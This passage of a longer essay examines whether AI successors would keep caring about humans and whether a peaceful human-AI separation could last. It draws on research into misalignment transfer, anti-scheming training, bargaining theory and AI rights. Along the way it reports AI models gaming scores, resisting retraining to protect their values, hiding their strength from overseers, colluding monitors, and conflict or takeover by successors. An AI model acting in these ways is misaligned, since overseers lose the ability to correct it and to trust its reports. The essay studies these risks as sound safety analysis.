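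A single rate of bad behaviour also leaves out what kind of harm to expect. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans. Models with almost the same overall rate could behave badly in very different ways. Hostility would matter more than flattery to humans living next to successors, even if it were much rarer.

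Researchers also disagree about how easily they can reverse the damage. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made models misaligned by training them on bad advice, teaching, criticism or summaries about medicine, finance or sport. Training on good examples of almost any one of these tasks then reduced misalignment to nearly zero, even when the good examples did not match the bad ones. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that recovery had seemed almost instant in its own experiments largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the answers were of similar length, models went back and forth between good and bad behaviour as the training changed.

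According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), three common remedies for bad behaviour in AI models, including later training on helpful and harmless answers, can remove the behaviour from ordinary tests but leave it in situations that resemble the original bad training. A successor treated this way might pass every inspection and still behave badly under particular conditions.

These experiments show that developers can change a model's apparent values with a few thousand examples, often by accident. They do not show that the values of much more capable systems would be equally unstable. But even if a developer instils good values, later training for a different purpose could weaken them.

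### Traits hidden in harmless data

AI companies often train new models on text written by older ones. An inspector who read all of it might still miss a trait that passed from one model to the next. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They filtered out everything but the numbers and trained a "student" model on the lists, and the student came to prefer that animal too. Students could also inherit misalignment from a teacher in this way.

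Loving owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to write, though the numbers contain no secret message in the ordinary sense. A student that starts as a copy of the same model can imitate those tendencies by changing internally in much the same way, so it comes to love owls too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes most of the effect to a single internal adjustment, which pushes the student's processing in the same direction that the instruction pushed the teacher's.

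Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a training method that uses less computing power because it trains a small add-on instead of the model's own parameters. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on whether the test began with the same standard instruction as the training. Before training, one model named the wolf as its favourite animal 8.9 per cent of the time. After training on numbers generated by a model that favoured wolves, it did so up to 50.4 per cent of the time with the instruction, but only about 13 per cent without it.

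In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed that the effect does not require LoRA by also producing it when they trained a whole model, though a very small one. They then varied how much the teacher and student had in common. The table shows how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and how much the probability of naming that animal typically rose in those cases.

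| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student (%) | Median rise in those cases (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97 | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47 | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16 | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19 | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18 | 1.9 |
| Different designs | 14 | 2.5 |

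Traits can therefore pass between unrelated models, but usually only weakly. A successor that trained a slightly modified copy of itself would run a greater risk of passing on its traits than one that built something new.

Askin and colleagues tested a method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher only scores them. Misalignment still passed to the student, and more strongly than when the student copied the teacher's answers. Developers therefore cannot make a bad teacher safe just by removing its writing from the training data. But a well-behaved teacher could repair a misaligned student, so the same process could help preserve good values.

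### Evidence that values might last

Goertzel thinks it would be easier for a developing AI system to hold human values than to fake them. He assumes that people teach the system consistently, in many real situations, while its intelligence grows to the human level, and that it has little computing power to spare. Human values are so complicated that faking them would require a second, equally complicated set of calculations. Liars face a similar difficulty because they have to remember both the truth and what they told everyone.

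He credits the idea partly to Richard Loosemore, who argued that an AI which wildly misread an instruction to make people happy would have misread simpler instructions long before. If it understood requests to stack blocks and write sonnets, it would also understand that people did not want it to wire their brains to a supply of pleasure. This argument gives good reason to expect an AI to understand what people want, but the orthogonality thesis allows that it could do so without wanting the same things.

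Goertzel's own argument is better because it explains why a system might come to share human values. But it works only if the system has little computing power to spare, and a much more capable successor would have plenty. Language models also imitate people they do not resemble, apparently without much difficulty. Goertzel admits that his thesis may hold only for some designs and that his justification for it is weak.

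Training on written principles might help a system learn what its makers meant. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document it calls a constitution, which explains how the company wants them to behave and why. A stated reason can settle cases that examples leave open. If the program in the video game could have understood the words "get the coin", it would have had some reason not to run past the coin.

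There is some evidence that training can make AI models less likely to secretly break instructions. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to consider, before acting, a short set of rules against doing so. OpenAI's o3 secretly broke instructions in 13 per cent of tests before the training and 0.4 per cent afterwards. However, the trained models were also more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

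AI systems may also help correct each other. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten faults, including deception, flattery and power seeking, out of small models. For each fault, five copies of Claude proposed methods, tried them and shared the results. The best methods also reduced the fault in a test Claude had not seen and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

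Twenty-eight human researchers proposed methods for seven of the faults, and Claude's best method beat the best human one for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison somewhat favored Claude, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and Claude's score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also caught Claude cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

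The most relevant experiment used a weaker system to improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. With about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging, because each generation of successors might have to pass its values to a more capable one. But the two models were close in ability, and the researchers did not check whether the improvement would survive long training on other tasks. Sonnet 5 could also work only on faults that someone already knew how to measure, and there might be no test for a new fault, such as a gradual loss of interest in what humans wanted.

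### Successors that build successors

AI systems already help build their successors. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate is rough because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. Humans still supervised the work. If the trend continues, humans may end up shaping the values of only the first few generations of AI systems.

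Small losses could then add up. Suppose each generation has a fixed probability *f* of passing on its concern for humans, and that once lost, the concern never returns. The chance that it survives *n* generations is *f*ⁿ.

| Chance of success in each generation (%) | After 10 generations (%) | After 50 generations (%) | After 100 generations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 | 99 | 95 | 90 |
| 99 | 90 | 61 | 37 |
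| 95 | 60 | 8 | 0.6 |

Fifty human generations take more than a thousand years, but fifty generations of AI systems would take less than 17 years if a new one appeared every four months. Posthumans who had children in the ordinary way would have much more time to notice what was going wrong.

The calculation is too pessimistic if later generations can correct earlier mistakes. Suppose a generation that cares about humans has a 5 per cent chance of being followed by one that doesn't, and a generation that doesn't care has a 20 per cent chance of being followed by one that does. In the long run, the chance that a given generation cares about humans settles at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80 per cent. Without correction, it would fall to about 8 per cent after 50 generations.

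A lost value can be restored only if someone notices that it is missing and wants it back. AI successors would have an advantage over humans, because they could store an exact copy of an early generation and ask it to judge later ones. Humans can't ask their ancestors from 1700 to judge them. But the successors would have to want the old copy's opinion and be willing to act on it. Humans living separately could not insist on this, and might not know that a new generation existed.

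The calculation also assumes that successors are no better at passing on values than their predecessors. They might be much better, because an agent with a reason to keep its own goals, like Häggström's paperclip machine, has the same reason to give them to its successors. Some AI models have already acted to protect their values from retraining.

This is good for humans only if the goals are good, since a successor that wanted Earth's land would be equally careful to pass on that goal. A successor could also fail to preserve a goal it wanted to keep, especially in a crisis like the one Chalmers imagined. If successors do become very good at preserving their goals, though, much will depend on which goals they have at that point.

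An agent with human-like values might not try to preserve them exactly. Many parents want their children to think for themselves, even if the children end up disagreeing with them. Goertzel expects that a careful AI system with human values would change in much the same ways as humans who carefully improved themselves, provided it thought that minds could matter equally whatever they were made of. It doesn't trouble him that both might move far from present human values. People who remained unenhanced would have more reason to worry, because the abandoned values might include a willingness to let them keep their land.

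### The danger of perfect transfer

Successors that inherited human values perfectly would inherit moral mistakes as well as moral knowledge. If Europeans in 1750 had built powerful successors that shared their values exactly and never changed, slavery might still be legal. Humans today probably have faults that their descendants will find just as obvious, and factory farming is likely one of them. Successors that inherited the present human attitude to weaker beings, which would then include humans, might protect a few that they found beautiful and use the rest for modest benefits.

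If successors were free to revise their values, they could correct mistakes in them, but they could also reason their way out of caring about humans. Their makers might try to make a few rules permanent, such as bans on killing, conquest and expulsion, and leave everything else open to revision. They would then have to pass on much less than all of human morality, and those rules would be almost all that humans needed to live apart in peace.

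But even a short list might contain a mistake. A permanent ban on interfering in human affairs would stop successors from rescuing digital people whom humans were mistreating. If the list allowed exceptions for serious wrongs, each new generation would have to decide which wrongs were serious, and its decision would depend on the values it had inherited.

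## Whether a peaceful separation would last

Research on the causes of war gives some reason to doubt the fifth premise of the ethical argument, that circumstances will not override the values of successors who want peace. Successors could keep a rule against conquest for a thousand generations and still end up at war with humans, because frightened humans might attack them first or a different group of successors might never have had the rule.

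### Why two sides fight when both would lose

War destroys part of whatever the two sides are fighting over, so both should prefer to divide it peacefully. The political scientist James Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist explanations for war* that, under very broad conditions, there is a bargain both sides prefer to war. Suppose humans and successors both want a resource worth 1, each side would win a war with probability 0.5, and the war would destroy 20 per cent of the resource. Each side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting. Any division that gives humans more than 0.4 and less than 0.6 is therefore better for both than war.

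Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might fight. They may have private information about their own strength and a motive to misrepresent it. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from an agreement but one cannot commit to keeping it once it becomes more powerful.

Misjudging strength can leave no deal that both sides would accept. If humans and successors each put their own chance of winning at 70 per cent, each expects 0.56 from war and will refuse anything less. Their demands add up to 1.12, more than there is to divide. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) thinks disagreements about strength are unusually likely between humans and AI systems. There are no earlier wars between them to learn from, nobody knows how to turn an AI's test scores into odds of military victory, and people used to treating AI as a tool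 may assume they cannot lose.

AI systems might also hide their strength. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows that if humans would halt any system they knew to be highly capable, such a system has a reason to seem weaker than it is, provided that it would lose little by hiding its strength and the hiding would be hard to detect. Even a system that cares about humans would have this reason, so concealment would not be evidence of bad intentions, though humans who discovered it would probably take it that way.

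### The commitment problem in numbers

Suppose humans and successors share a resource worth 1 in each of three periods. Humans would have a 50% chance of winning a war now but only a 5% chance of winning a later one. The winner keeps the resource for all remaining periods, and a war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1.

If humans fight now, they can expect 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.4. If they wait, they can get at most the whole resource in the first period, worth 1. After that, successors could expect 0.95 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.8 from a war over the remaining 2, so they would concede at most 0.2 to avoid one. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 to humans, so they do better by attacking at once.

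War now is worth 1.4 to each side, less than the 1.5 each would get from an equal division in every period. But once the first period is over, selfish successors could get 1.8 by fighting and only 1 by continuing to share equally. Humans can foresee this, so they have no reason to trust a promise to share. Successors who expect humans to attack also have a reason to strike first.

Several changes would make peace the better choice for humans:

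| Situation | Value to humans of war now | Highest value to humans of peace |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Humans' chance of winning now is only 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| War costs each side 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Humans' chance falls to 0.3 in the second period and 0.05 in the third | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Successors are certain to share equally throughout | 1.4 | 1.5 |

Humans no longer have a reason to attack once their current chance of winning falls below about 43 per cent. Peace can therefore last because humans are weak, but that weakness also leaves them with little protection later.

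Higher losses from war would make an attack less attractive to humans now and increase what successors would concede later to avoid a war. In the example, a loss of 0.2 to each side is just enough to make peace as good as war for humans. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) describes the same result for states, that a declining power will hold back only if it would lose enough in a war. But successors might eventually be able to defeat humans without losses. They would then concede only 0.1, and humans would be deterred from attacking now only if their losses would reach 0.4.

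A slow shift in power is safer than a sudden one, because the stronger side still has to make concessions along the way. In the example, humans have no reason to attack if their chance of winning in the second period is at least 15 per cent, even if it then falls to 5 per cent. Goldstein expects shifts towards AI to be fast, since new abilities can appear suddenly and AI systems may speed up their own improvement. Enhanced children would take about twenty years to grow up, so a shift towards posthumans would probably be slower.

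Humans could also stop building more capable AI systems instead of fighting the ones they have. Their motive would be the same as for a preventive war, but far fewer people would die. The systems might still resist. As Goldstein points out, an agreement to give humans an off switch would itself weaken the systems, and an agreement that let the systems improve themselves would strengthen them. Each concession changes who would win the next dispute, which makes it hard to find a compromise.

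The example shows that two parties who would both gain from peace can each have a rational motive for war, but it does not show that humans would attack. It counts the loss of the resource as the only harm from defeat, and most people would think an even chance of extinction much worse than that. It also treats each population as a single decision-maker.

### How successors could show that they were safe

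Ethical successors would not take everything once they were strong, but this would affect humans' decision only if they knew it. Suppose humans are unsure whether successors will keep sharing equally or will concede only 0.2 after the first period. If the two sides divide the first period's resource equally, humans must be at least 87.5 per cent sure that successors will keep sharing equally for peace to be at least as good as war. If successors let humans have the whole resource in the first period, 25 per cent is enough.

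Generosity at the start would therefore make the separation much safer, but it would not be good evidence that the successors were ethical. Selfish successors would give just as much, since they would still get 1.8 later.

States face a similar difficulty. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure its rivals if AI were about to give it decisive military power. Making a credible promise seems hard if the rivals are very confident that the United States would gain this power and use it against them, but much easier if they are uncertain. Successors might only need to keep humans from becoming afraid enough to attack, without proving that they were harmless.

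Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* discusses several ways to make promises binding. The parties to a treaty could deposit money that they would lose if they broke the treaty, or build robots together to enforce it. AI systems could share their code to prove how they would behave. A deposit only works if the stronger party cannot rob whoever holds it, and humans might not be able to find such a holder. The other two methods require humans to understand machines that cleverer beings helped to design.

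A programming contest in 2015 illustrates how difficult that could be. The organisers imagined two countries that had agreed to inspect each other's nuclear warheads before dismantling them. Human contestants had to write inspection software that looked legitimate to human experts who read it but would accept fake warheads. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling warheads it had kept.

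One way AI systems could make their commitments verifiable, according to Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, is with tools that reveal what happens inside them. But Assadi warns that systems built like today's may not understand their own workings much better than people understand their own brains. Mohseni adds that any device would have to bind a party that might later become smart enough to get around it, and recommends building such devices while humans can still halt the development of more capable systems.

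A clear border would make it easier to notice a broken promise. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies limit their wars by settling on conspicuous stopping places, such as a coastline. Anyone who crosses the water has obviously broken the arrangement, while an advance of a few miles inland is easier to excuse. AI systems might have no cities, civilians or territory, which would leave few such limits for them and humans to settle on. Goldstein proposes, among other things, giving them land. Posthumans would already have cities and civilians, but at first they would share those cities with other humans.

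### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that current law pushes humans and AI systems towards conflict. Companies own AI systems and have strong reason to switch off or retrain any whose goals differ from the company's. This gives such a system a reason to resist, which gives humans more reason to destroy it. Whatever the other does, each side does best by disabling the other first, even though both would be better off at peace.

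A law against switching off AI systems would not solve this problem. Humans could not credibly promise to keep it as the systems grew stronger, and it would benefit the systems only by making humans worse off. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would also fail, because a side that had been destroyed could not seek a remedy for the breach.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. Humans might then offer computing power in return for a cure for cancer. If one side cheated, the other would lose only that bargain and could sue. Billions of such exchanges would give both sides a growing income that war would end.

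Trade can remove humans' reason to attack in the three-period example. Suppose trade with humans brings successors an extra 0.15 in each of the last two periods, and war would end that trade. Peace would then be worth more to successors, so they would concede up to 0.5 instead of 0.2. Humans could get as much as 1.5 from peace, even before counting their own gains from trade, and would have no reason to attack.

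But the proposal depends on humans still having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect comparative advantage to keep human work valuable for longer than many people think, though it does not guarantee that humans would earn enough to live on. They also accept that AI rights would leave many routes to catastrophic conflict.

### A social contract with superintelligence

Sekatskaya proposes a broader bargain. Deleting an AI system would be a crime, and each system would own its parameters and the computers it needs to exist. In return, the systems would pay taxes, be legally responsible for their actions, and contribute to science and the economy. Both sides would gradually extend rights and relax restrictions as they came to trust each other.

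She thinks a superintelligence would try to seize power mainly because humans could otherwise turn it off. Removing that threat would remove much of the motive, but it would also remove one of the few ways humans could punish the system for breaking the contract. Whether the peace lasted would then depend heavily on the system's reasons for staying loyal.

Sekatskaya gives several reasons why a peaceful separation might last. The system might have moral values that it regarded as part of itself and would refuse to give up, just as a person would refuse a pill that would stop them caring about babies, even if offered a reward. There would also be many superintelligences, with a shared interest in stopping any one of them from taking over. And war would threaten the power stations, chip factories and supply chains that humans run and AI systems need.

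The moral reason could last indefinitely, but it assumes that successors already have good values, and a contract was supposed to work without that assumption. Successors would stop depending on human infrastructure if robots could do the work. Sekatskaya replies that starting a war would still be an unnecessary risk. However, that risk would shrink as the gap in power grew. She accepts that no contract can guarantee peace.

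Mohseni makes the objection precise by considering AI systems that care nothing for humans. Let *x* be the share of all resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. Let *D* be the fraction of the systems' output that depends on human cooperation, and *C* the cost that humans could impose if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the same output. The systems will leave humans that share only if

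*D* + *C* > *x*.

Suppose humans need 10 per cent of output to be no worse off. If their cooperation accounts for 15 per cent of output, an agreement that gives them this share is possible. If it accounts for only 5 per cent, they must also be able to destroy or withhold more than another 5 per cent. If output then grows a hundredfold while the damage humans can do stays the same, that damage as a share of output, *C*, falls to a hundredth of its earlier value. The Lakota treaty failed in much the same way, once the United States wanted the land more than it feared another war.

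Biology has a similar case. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, which descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells more than a billion years ago. Mohseni cites *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way of doing their essential work.

Courts could protect humans for longer, but only if someone enforced their judgments. Mohseni argues that once humans were too weak to enforce them, the enforcer would have to be another AI system or a restraint inside the system itself. Either way, humans would again be relying on the values of AI.

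Contracts, like trade, keep the peace only while the two sides need each other. The more completely successors moved away and built their own industry, the less they would lose by breaking an agreement. Mohseni accepts that humans would be no worse off if successors could get everything they wanted without taking what humans had. But successors could ruin humans without breaking a contract, by outbidding them for land, energy and materials.

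### Competition among successors

Even if most successors kept their promises, one aggressive faction might end the separation. The others could restrain it, as Sekatskaya hopes, but competition might gradually change which kind of successor was most common.

Suppose successors that care about humans leave them 10 per cent of their resources in each round of growth, uncaring successors leave them nothing, and every group grows in proportion to what it keeps. If the uncaring successors start with 1 per cent of the total, they will hold half of it after about 44 rounds, even if no successor changes its mind about humans.

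Punishment can stop uncaring AI systems from spreading. In Mohseni's model, they spread only if their expected punishment is smaller than the share that caring systems give up. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and confiscate 40 per cent of what those systems hold, the expected loss is 20 per cent, which outweighs an advantage of 10 per cent. But if the monitors are AI systems from the same population, and the uncaring ones do not report each other, this protection fails once more than half of the population is uncaring. Mohseni therefore recommends monitors from outside the population, though humans might not be capable enough to do this.

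The danger is much smaller if successors give up very little by leaving humans alone. Successors who gave up only the sunlight that reaches Earth would take about ten billion rounds of growth to fall as far behind. Selection against kindness would therefore be strongest early, when successors still depended on Earth and sparing humans required a noticeable share of their resources.

Assadi describes the broader risk as an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He gives farming as a historical example. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but an area of farmland supported more people, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over land. In space, successors that used everything they had to reproduce and claim more territory might similarly replace those that used some of their resources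 for art, pleasure or the protection of humans.

He thinks a world government, strong cooperation among independent powers, or a strong advantage for defenders could each prevent this. If someone gives each of these a 50 per cent chance of arising, assuming the earlier ones don't, the chance that none arises is 12.5 per cent. If they also believe that nothing else would prevent an evolutionary future, they must give it at least that probability.

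A government of all successors could forbid attacks on humans, and it would be compatible with peaceful separation if it made laws only for successors. But humans would then depend on a single institution and would have nobody to turn to if its policy changed.

Cooperation without a government has sometimes worked. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into places and drew lots for them. Boats moved one place each day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, and each had a direct interest in catching cheats. Posthumans or AIs would have much less reason to stop a rival from taking land from humans, unless they cared about humans or expected to be the rival's next victims.

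### Defence and distance

If defence were much easier than attack, a small group could live as it liked while others competed around it. Assadi suggests that some hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andamanese, once had this kind of protection because no farmers had ships that could reach and displace them. It lasted only as long as outsiders lacked such ships, and the Great Andamanese lost their land after British ships arrived.

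Humans would need defence to be far more effective than attack for the same resources. Suppose they hold a millionth of all resources and a hostile faction of successors holds 1 per cent. The faction then has ten thousand times as much as humans do. If it spends a tenth of its resources on attack and humans spend all of theirs on defence, each unit of defence has to stop a thousand units of attack.

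Weapons that threaten terrible damage can help a weak party more than weapons that only block an attack. Assadi points out that North Korea has far more influence than most countries with such small economies, because it has nuclear weapons and could shell Seoul. Humans could try to deter successors in the same way as long as successors had something on Earth to lose. However, a weapon that could destroy successors might also give even peaceful ones a good reason to disarm humans.

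Distance would protect humans in some ways. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a fleet from there travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take more than four centuries to arrive. Successors that far away would have few accidental conflicts with humans and little reason to fear a sudden attack from Earth.

It is less clear that distance would favour defenders in a war. A one-kilogram object moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries about seven times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. A planet cannot move out of the way, and an attacker can aim at it from very far away. Distance would also make promises harder to check. News from the nearest star would be more than four years old, so humans might not know that their neighbours had built something new.

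Emigration also would not protect humans from successors who stayed behind. If the peaceful successors left for other stars and an aggressive faction remained in the solar system, humans would have lost their most likely protectors.

The expansion of the universe will eventually put distant groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach, but Assadi notes that this will take tens of billions of years. The Sun will probably make Earth too hot for life in about one billion years. Successors elsewhere in our galaxy would stay within reach throughout that time.

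For humans on Earth, distance mostly delays contact. Assadi, crediting Lukas Finnveden, notes that the same problems of competition return whenever civilisations from different planets meet. A delay of ten thousand years, about as long as humans have farmed, would still be very valuable. But the successors who came back might descend from a different faction from the one that had promised to leave humans alone.
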